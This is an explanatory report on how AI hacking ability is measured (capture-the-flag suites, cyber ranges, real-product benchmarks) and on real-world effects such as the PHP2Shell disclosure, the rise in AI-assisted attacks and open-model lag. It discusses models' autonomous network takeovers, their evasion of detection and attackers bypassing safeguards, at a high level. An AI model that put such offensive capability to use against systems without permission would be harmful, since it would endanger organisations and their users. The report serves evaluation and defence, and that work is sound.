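In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to recover a hidden string, called a flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. A computer can check the answer instantly, and a convincing explanation doesn't count without the correct string.

Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. Cybench measures each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 25 hours. These times cost the testers nothing to collect, but they come from the fastest team on each task, so a typical professional might need much longer.

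AISI has a suite of 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Success rates on Irregular's own hard tasks rose similarly, from near zero until mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn, according to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*.

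The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four figures are whole multiples of 1/105, which suggests that AISI used 21 expert tasks with five runs each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 runs and Mythos Preview in 72. That difference is much too small to rank them, especially since AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% a few weeks earlier.

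Even the expert tasks test one skill at a time and, like contest puzzles, always have a solution.

### Reproducing known flaws

Using flaws from real software makes a test more realistic. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. Google's automated testing service, OSS-Fuzz, found the flaws, and the projects had since fixed them. In the main task, an agent gets a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and has to write a test that triggers the flaw.

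This measures whether a model can navigate a large program that was not designed as a puzzle. The large number of tasks also makes the scores much more precise. If each task counts once, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points with 1,507 tasks, compared with about 21 points with 21 tasks.

CyberGym doesn't test the beginning or end of an attack. The description tells the agent what to look for, and the agent only has to trigger the flaw, which is usually much easier than using it to take control of a computer. ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, does cover taking control, but it also supplies the flaws. Because an automated tool found all the flaws in CyberGym, it probably contains too many of the kinds that such tools are good at finding. It doesn't include mistakes such as leaving a database open with its factory password.

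Published flaws have fixes, and often explanations, that are also public. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that a model may therefore succeed on them through a mix of reasoning and recall. The same problem is part of why SWE-bench Verified is no longer a useful coding test.

### Attacks with many steps

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine its skills. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network and involves a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, so evaluators can score a model that completes only part of the attack.

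A long attack is hard because one failure can end it. If each of the 32 steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 19% of the time (0.95<sup>32</sup>). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 72% of the time. An improvement that would barely show up in a test of single steps can therefore nearly quadruple the success rate for the whole attack.

Long attacks are easier than this calculation implies, because a real agent that fails at a step can read the error message and try something else. If the agent gets one independent second try at every step, a success rate of 95% per try becomes 99.75% per step, and the whole attack succeeds 92% of the time. A second try doesn't help, however, if the agent lacks the idea that the step requires.

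In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that it completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps. If all the steps were equally hard, a model with a 30% chance of finishing would average only about 12 steps in its failed attempts. So Mythos Preview probably completed much of the attack easily but got stuck at a few much harder steps.

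AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 by AISI's later count, though The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10. With so few attempts, these figures are very uncertain. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

The newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed at the ordinary office computers between it and the industrial equipment, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

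### Hacking time horizons

AISI calculates time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software, using self-contained tasks and a success rate of 80%. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. A horizon becomes 2.8 times as long in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, and AISI could not tell whether their results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

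A separate study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, with ten professional security experts, found similar growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the study's doubling time as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time at tasks that take experts about three hours. The three-hour figure isn't comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes because it uses a lower success rate and newer models. However, the similar growth rates make it less likely that AISI's choice of tasks produced the trend.

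AISI has measured times for only a little over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. As with METR's horizons, a consistent error in these times would not change the growth rate. The trend doesn't depend on any single model either. Before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5 months whichever model was left out.

The bigger problem is that the tasks have become too easy. Only six are estimated to take people more than eight hours, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five, and with the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. AISI therefore doesn't know how long a task must be before these models become unreliable. It says that without the token limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

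But the limit of 2.5 million tokens makes the test much less realistic. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's newest range used 73.1 million tokens, so the limit would have stopped it about 3% of the way through.

### Zero Energy

That range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range tests whether a model can find and use a route that nobody planted.

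The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Office work, administration and research have separate systems of accounts. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software monitors the machines for malicious activity.

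Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a login for any of the company's accounts. AISI gave it the goal of taking administrative control of the research section's Windows machines and told it nothing about how to do so.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
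| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These results leave little doubt that the model can reliably break into this network, since a model with a 75% chance of success per run would succeed in all 12 runs only about 3% of the time. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, and a different design might have stopped the model every time.

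How the models worked matters at least as much as their score. AISI found that they formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. A model that could only repeat known attacks would be much less dangerous to a company that keeps its software up to date, because most of those attacks would fail.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Such a range takes five months to build, and at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of security task that models can handle more than doubles in that period. Evaluators can no longer use Zero Energy to tell which of the two Astra models is more likely to succeed, but they can still use it to compare speed and cost. On this network, GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor, at about 40% of the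 cost.

### Real products with no planted flaw

A simulated network contains only what its builders put in it, whereas Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real phones, routers, and software such as databases, often in their latest versions. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or tell the model where to look. It sets the starting position, the tools and the goal, such as reading a protected file, and hides a flag that the model can obtain only by reaching the goal. Every model therefore faces the same challenge, even if each solves it differently.

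Nobody knows beforehand how hard a challenge is or whether a solution exists, so Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the system's complexity, its protections and how closely other researchers have examined it. These predictions go out of date as companies repair flaws and researchers publish new ones. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time.

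Irregular also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the 226 challenges on which GPT-6 Astra had 86 successes, and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. For these two models, the labels predict difficulty poorly below the Elite level. The challenges that are hard for the models may differ from those that are hard for Irregular's experts, as was the case with AI and people at AtCoder.

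The zero for Elite challenges may rest on too few attempts to show a clear limit. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol's 34 successes require at least 195 challenges below Elite, which leaves at most 31 Elite ones. A model that failed all 31 could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%. If there were only ten, the rate could be over 25%.

Astra found zero-days in a widely used database, a browser component and an up-to-date phone. The database flaw let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. The phone flaw let an app that had permission only to read text messages change or delete them. The browser result was less complete because Irregular had turned off the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. An attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

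Some of the challenges use older software with known flaws, so not all 86 successes involved zero-days. Those challenges test whether a model can build a working attack, while the ones with up-to-date software also test whether it can discover a flaw.

### Whether the results fit OpenAI's Critical threshold

AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. FrontierCyber is more relevant to the threshold's first condition, which covers zero-day exploits, and Zero Energy is more relevant to the second, which covers complete and novel attacks.

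In Zero Energy the models had only a goal, worked without human help and devised new techniques, all of which the second condition requires. It is less clear whether they carried out a complete attack, because AISI had misconfigured the network's router. This let a model reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world, so Zero Energy can't show whether the models would have managed that first stage.

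The result has some value despite the mistake, because the models still had to take over the research section and real companies misconfigure routers too. But AISI meant to test a network without such an opening.

The network was hardened by some definitions but not others. It followed many recommended practices, and outside experts had reviewed its design. But AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because they did not work well on simulated machines. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the network's software had no security updates from September 2026 or later. A company that keeps its updates current and all its protections on would be harder to attack.

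Irregular judged that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. AISI's results are compatible with this, because Zero Energy wasn't fully hardened either. Like OpenAI's own tests, both sets of results support the Critical rating only if "hardened" means well protected by ordinary professional standards.

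The ordinary meaning is better for deciding on safeguards, since few organisations have every protection switched on. The two sets of results are also less independent than they look, because Irregular helped AISI build its harder capture-the-flag tasks and also tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Zero Energy is the more independent check because a government body ran it, but AISI published the results almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

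### Where the tests are too easy or too strict

None of AISI's published ranges has human defenders. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI team responded to warnings.

An agent in an undefended range can retry without risk of being caught. In the 32-step example, allowing a second try at each step raised the success rate from 19% to 92%. If each failed try had a 20% chance of getting the attacker thrown out, the success rate would be about 68%. An agent that needed dozens of tries at a hard step would almost certainly get caught.

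Irregular's results suggest that avoiding detection is a weak point. On a suite of 22 smaller challenges, Astra's average success rate was 100% at both attacking simulated networks and finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion it was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evasion figure must come from a small number of tasks, since the 22 challenges are split among three categories. Still, it is striking that the newer model barely improved at evasion, which the ranges hardly test.

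A fast response could partly make up for this. In AISI's July incident, staff stopped all the runs within an hour of starting to investigate, which would be soon enough to interrupt even the fastest Zero Energy run. But they were stopping their own agents on machines they controlled. A company must first notice the attack, and a small company may have nobody watching at night.

Real networks differ from Zero Energy in other ways too. Most organisations use cloud services to manage logins, while Zero Energy ran entirely on its own machines. It also had no real users and no forgotten old equipment. Zorz reports that AISI considers such a network unusual today. Users who make mistakes and old machines that nobody updates would probably make an attack easier, but cloud security could make it harder. Copying a company's data without being noticed is also a harder goal than the one AISI set.

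Other choices make the models look weaker than they might be when used by a skilled attacker. AISI noted that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the Zero Energy results. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is the main focus of Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking. On The Last Ones, models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens. A criminal group with $10,000 could pay for about 60 Zero Energy runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

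AISI ran this test with the models' safeguards switched off, as in its other tests. Contamination is less of a concern for Zero Energy than for CyberGym, because AISI built the network privately and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. FrontierCyber also reduces the problem by using current software, though a model may still recall a published attack on an older version.

The biggest weakness in any claim that these models are superhuman is the lack of good human comparisons. AISI's 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate, and a team could presumably finish sooner than one person. To judge whether 15.4 hours is fast for Zero Energy, AISI would need to know how long a good team of professionals takes on the same network with the same goal. Costs are easier to compare. At $100 an hour, a human expert who needed two hours or more would cost more than the model's $168.

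Epoch AI relays a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as predictions of harm. It is weaker evidence that the tests exaggerate what the models can do, because GPT-5.5's public version had safeguards and criminals need time to learn new tools.

### The missing tests of defence

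All the main results so far are about attack. Much less is known about how well models defend a network, and a high attack score is a poor measure of that.

Repairing flaws is the easiest part of defence to test. *BountyBench* (2025) uses 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies had offered rewards, and covers both attack and defence, from discovering a flaw to repairing it. The rewards range from $10 to $30,485, so two models that each repair ten flaws could have done work of very different value. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) argue that other tests are too limited in scale or scope and miss the full path from discovering a flaw to fixing it, which their benchmark, CyberGym-E2E, tries to cover.

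A test of repairs has to check that the attack no longer works and that the program still does its job. Without the second check, deleting the vulnerable feature would pass as a repair, even if customers relied on that feature.

Detecting intruders is harder to test because a defender sees far more harmless activity than attacks. Suppose a network records a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. A model that recognises 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day along with the ten real ones. This model would score very well on a benchmark with equal numbers of malicious and harmless events, but staff who had to read its warnings might soon start ignoring them.

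In April AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Irregular has suggested challenges in which a model must reach its goal without setting off alarms. Both would make attack scores more realistic. If AI models also defended these ranges, the same runs could measure defence by how often the defending model stopped an attack and how much legitimate work it interrupted.

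## Attack and defence when models find software flaws

Almost no good tests of defence exist, so the best evidence on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more comes from what happened to real software in 2026. Both sides can now use models that find flaws about as well as human experts. Once a flaw is found, an attacker needs only a working exploit, but a defender protects nobody until someone repairs the flaw and the owners of the affected machines install the repair.

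### From discovery to installation

Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software has to confirm that it is real and report it privately to the maintainers. The maintainers check the report, write a fix, make sure it breaks nothing else and release it. Until then, everyone involved is supposed to keep the flaw secret, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Each owner of an affected machine then has to install the fix, often after testing it with their own software.

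AI has made the search for flaws much faster. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives organisations responsible for important software early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

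Repairs lagged far behind reports. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and only 97, or 6%, had a confirmed fix. An article reposted on longform.social reports that 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%, had been patched. The project was only about six weeks old, so more repairs were probably on the way. But several maintainers had told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

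Maintainers also have to handle many bad reports. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid developers who look after the programming language PHP. One of them reads every report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team decides. Between July and October 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

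If a project receives 20 valid reports a week and can repair five flaws a week, its backlog grows by 780 a year. A model that finds more flaws makes the backlog grow faster. A model that writes good fixes would help, but it can do little to get those fixes installed, because that depends on millions of people who may not know they run the software.

Suppose that finding a flaw takes 60 days, repairing it takes 30, and installing the fix everywhere takes 90. If AI makes finding and repairing ten times as fast, the total falls from 180 days to 99. Installation still takes 90 of those days, and they may be the most dangerous, because the fix is public by then and attackers can study it.

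### Why defenders might gain more

If a developer initially restricts a powerful model to defenders, they can use it to find and fix flaws in the weeks or months before attackers have anything similar. This assumes that no other company openly releases an equally good model, nobody steals or resells access, and the early users include the people who maintain the vulnerable software. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of Glasswing named companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with the Linux Foundation, but much of the internet depends on small projects that no large organisation runs.

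Defenders also have the source code, while someone attacking a commercial product often has only the compiled program, which is harder to read. Defenders know how their system should behave and can test it openly. But with open-source software, attackers can read the same code and run the same model on it.

The biggest advantage for defenders is that a single repair can remove a flaw from every copy of a program. An attacker who planned to use that flaw against a thousand companies then has to find another. This advantage is greater if similar models tend to find the same flaws. Suppose attackers find 50 flaws that defenders have already listed. If the defenders have repaired everything on their list, the attackers have no flaws left to use, but if they have repaired only a random 6%, the attackers still have about 47.

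### Why attackers might gain more

Attackers need only one way in. If each of a company's 100 systems has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Halving the risk for every system lowers that chance only to 39%.

This argument holds only if getting in is enough to cause harm. In a well-designed network, the intruder still has to reach something valuable without being noticed. If each of ten further steps carries a 20% chance of detection, only about 11% of intruders get through undetected. Defenders need only one of those steps to trigger an alarm, as long as someone is ready to respond.

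Attackers also benefit from machines that nobody updates. Some run software that its maker no longer supports, and others control equipment that the owner can't easily switch off. Better models can find new flaws in these machines or build exploits for old ones, and the flaws will never be fixed. The harm depends on whether the machines are connected to the internet and what else an intruder can reach from them.

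Finally, attackers can use a fix to locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program. AI makes this much faster, as Astra's results on already repaired browser flaws suggest. The argument depends on attackers being able to build an exploit before most owners install the fix. Building one used to take skill and time, which gave owners time to install the fix, but they are now losing that time.

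On these arguments, whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends on who runs the software. Browsers and large cloud services have well-paid security teams and can update themselves within days, so their defenders should gain a lot from AI. A small company with an old web server will probably be worse off, because its attackers get better tools while its own security practices stay the same.

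### Automated repair and government trials

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, tested whether AI could find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered automated systems that searched 54 million lines of code based on real open-source projects. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together, the systems found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% a year earlier. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair.

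DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. According to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, one success could be a repair, a demonstration that a flaw exists or an assessment of a bug report, so $152 is not the cost of finding and repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them repaired. That figure is too high for a single system, because all the teams were doing the same work, but it is a better guide to the cost of the whole exercise.

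The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They produced 11 repairs for real flaws, all in Java. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams found 83 more vulnerabilities in real software in a follow-up that ended in March 2026. *SoK* (2026), a study of the challenge, calls the final the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis. But the final tested only part of what defenders have to do, because a repair counted without any customer having to install it.

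A British trial went further because the organisations that looked for flaws could also repair their own services. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used leading models to check their public code. They found 407 issues at a cost of £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each. The organisations already knew about some of these issues and had contained them, but others were new and critical, including one that could have let an outsider take control of the code behind an important digital service. The organisations repaired all the critical flaws and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

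The £13,000 excludes the cost of staff, who did much of the work. In one team, a person checked every line of the findings. The government concluded that agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them, and that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams organised the work. If the choice of model does matter less, attackers with a slightly weaker model and a good process may find flaws almost as well as defenders do.

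### The dispute about Glasswing

Outsiders have found it hard to judge how much Glasswing achieved. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months. It found many discrepancies, and the dates were misleading because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. But it concluded that AI tools are very valuable for finding flaws.

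Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, because publishing them would help attackers. That reason disappears once a flaw is repaired and most users have installed the fix, so the published share of the findings should keep growing. A reliable count of repairs would be more useful than the headline figure of 10,000, because finding a flaw makes users safer only if it is then repaired.

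Anthropic has since extended the project to about 150 more organisations and said in its post about the expansion that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. OpenAI also restricts access. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in April OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, only to vetted experts. Restricted access slows attackers but also excludes defenders the companies haven't approved, who may need the most help.

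### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, defenders raced to protect servers from a pair of flaws in PHP, called PHP2Shell, as attackers raced to exploit them. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, and under some conditions the flaws let an outsider run programs on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that funds much of PHP's development, explains in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that a human developer noticed the first signs of the main flaw in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this a structural failure.

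AI helped show how dangerous the flaw was. The security firm Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the audit and that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol. On 11 August, Calif reported a way to take over servers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and 13 days later Google's security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it. This is good evidence that people with similar models find the same flaws, and a reason for urgency, because attackers might have found this one too. Calif said it had used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

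Calif found the attack in 12 days. Repairing the flaw took another 71 days, although it was the top priority for the PHP Foundation's security staff, who eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. AI helped them check and group reports, but the foundation says people made every decision and worked on every patch.

The flaws' official identifiers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, shortly before the release. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user had broken the embargo without knowing about it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, adds that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, which sped up other people's attempts to build their own. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October,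 but couldn't release the fix sooner because it was still being packaged.

A few hours before the release, the software company Chainguard published the fix to its customers. This protected them but also let attackers study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploits justified publishing early. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up.

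At least one attacker seems to have known about the flaw before the leak. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that someone tried to exploit it on 17 October against a honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw. They might have heard about it from one of the many people preparing the fix, or found it themselves. Mass activity began shortly after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

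Many owners took their websites offline while they waited, and others had trouble with the update. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes people spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and whether it had installed. The hosting company DreamHost updated its whole network, which protected customers who did nothing.

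Greig reports that an analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, had versions that no longer receive patches. Not all of these were necessarily vulnerable, but the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws a month later. One of them came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, so owners who had already updated had to do so again.

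The feared mass break-in had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that researchers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit PHP2Shell from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A different set of decoys recorded 35 successful attacks, but their owner had deliberately made them easy to exploit. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that an attack on a European government agency had used PHP2Shell.

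Some real attacks succeeded. Tsai quotes the security company Dream, which found traces of what appeared to be a Chinese campaign using AI. The campaign had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. This is serious for the victims, but the number is tiny compared with the millions of servers running PHP.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. The small number of known break-ins doesn't show that it was, because the response may have prevented others. The flaw was also harder to exploit on busy servers than on quiet test machines, which would have limited the damage anyway. But the security company Trail of Bits reportedly has an unpublished exploit that works under normal conditions, so this difficulty won't protect servers permanently. Given what people knew on 21 October, urgent patching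 was clearly right. Taking websites offline is harder to judge without knowing what each one would have lost in a break-in.

### The rise in attacks

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

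Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate was more than seven times that of the spring, when the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month. On 5 December, the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026).

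A rise in reported breaches doesn't prove that AI caused it. A single break-in at a company that handles data for hundreds of others can produce hundreds of reports. Organisations may also be looking harder for intruders, or reporting incidents they would once have ignored. PHP2Shell can't explain the Japanese figures, because those figures end the day before the earliest recorded attempt to exploit it. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but this is weaker evidence than a count of breaches in which investigators found signs of AI use.

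Even clear evidence that an attacker used AI doesn't show that the attack depended on it. A criminal who asks a model to write a program may have been able to write it without help. Companies that run closed models can check their records to see how much help an attacker got, but nobody has such records for an open model run on a criminal's own computer. Investigators could compare attacks that AI makes much easier with ones it hardly affects, such as those by dishonest employees. If only the first group grew, AI would be a much more likely cause of the increase.

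The NCSC's account is the most convincing of these because it describes how the attackers worked. It also suggests that the main change so far is in the cost of attacks. Most of the attacks the NCSC saw needed only a model that could try familiar methods against many poorly protected targets, not one that could discover zero-days.

### How long a head start lasts

Restricting a closed model helps only until attackers can use a similar one without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

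AISI reached this estimate by comparing release dates. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the longer gap less reliable because it had few simulated networks to test on. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

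Open models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on that network, but an attacker who can tolerate failures could make about 70 attempts for the price of one Claude run.

If the gap stays the same, open models would be as good as Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and as good as GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps in ability. The first period overlaps with the autumn rise in attacks, but the familiar methods the NCSC described may not have needed models that good.

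PHP2Shell gives a rough idea of what defenders can do in that time. It took 71 days to repair. At that pace, a four-month head start would leave about 50 days to install the fix, and a seven-month head start about 140. Well-run organisations can install an urgent fix in either period. No head start is long enough for the 758,000 addresses running unsupported versions of PHP, whose owners need to replace the software or disconnect the machines.

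The head start may also be shorter than AISI's estimate. Attackers can sometimes get past a closed model's safeguards or buy stolen access, and Calif's audit did not need a restricted model. But a model alone does not make a criminal as skilled as Calif's researchers, who knew where in PHP to look.

### When the remedy is a new standard

Most flaws are mistakes in a particular program, and its maintainers can fix them without changing anything else. A weakness in a cryptographic algorithm, a mathematical method that keeps messages secret or proves who sent them, is much harder to fix. Every program that uses the algorithm correctly has the same weakness, and both ends of a connection have to agree on a replacement.

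The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December 2026, says that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, and they have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

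Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). It too saw no immediate threat. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard on which much of online finance depends.

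The remedy is to move to the newer standards. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the change, and both companies now plan to finish their own moves in the first half of 2027. Defenders have an unusual advantage because the replacement already exists and organisations can adopt it without knowing what is wrong with the old algorithms. But they have to find every place that uses the old algorithms, including equipment that may not accept an update. Some of the damage would also be permanent, because if a weakness lets attackers read encrypted messages, they can read any old ones they have stored even after everyone has switched.

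Secrecy about the methods gives organisations time to switch, but two companies have already found such weaknesses separately, so others may too. If open models reached the same ability four to seven months after the announcement, that would be between April and early July 2027. The actual gap could be longer, since AISI measures it from a closed model's release and these models are unreleased. It could also be shorter, because the companies made their discoveries before they announced them, and other researchers now know that such weaknesses exist. Anthropic and OpenAI may finish switching in time, but a bank with thousands of old machines would have to move much faster than most owners of PHP servers did.

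## Models that hack without permission

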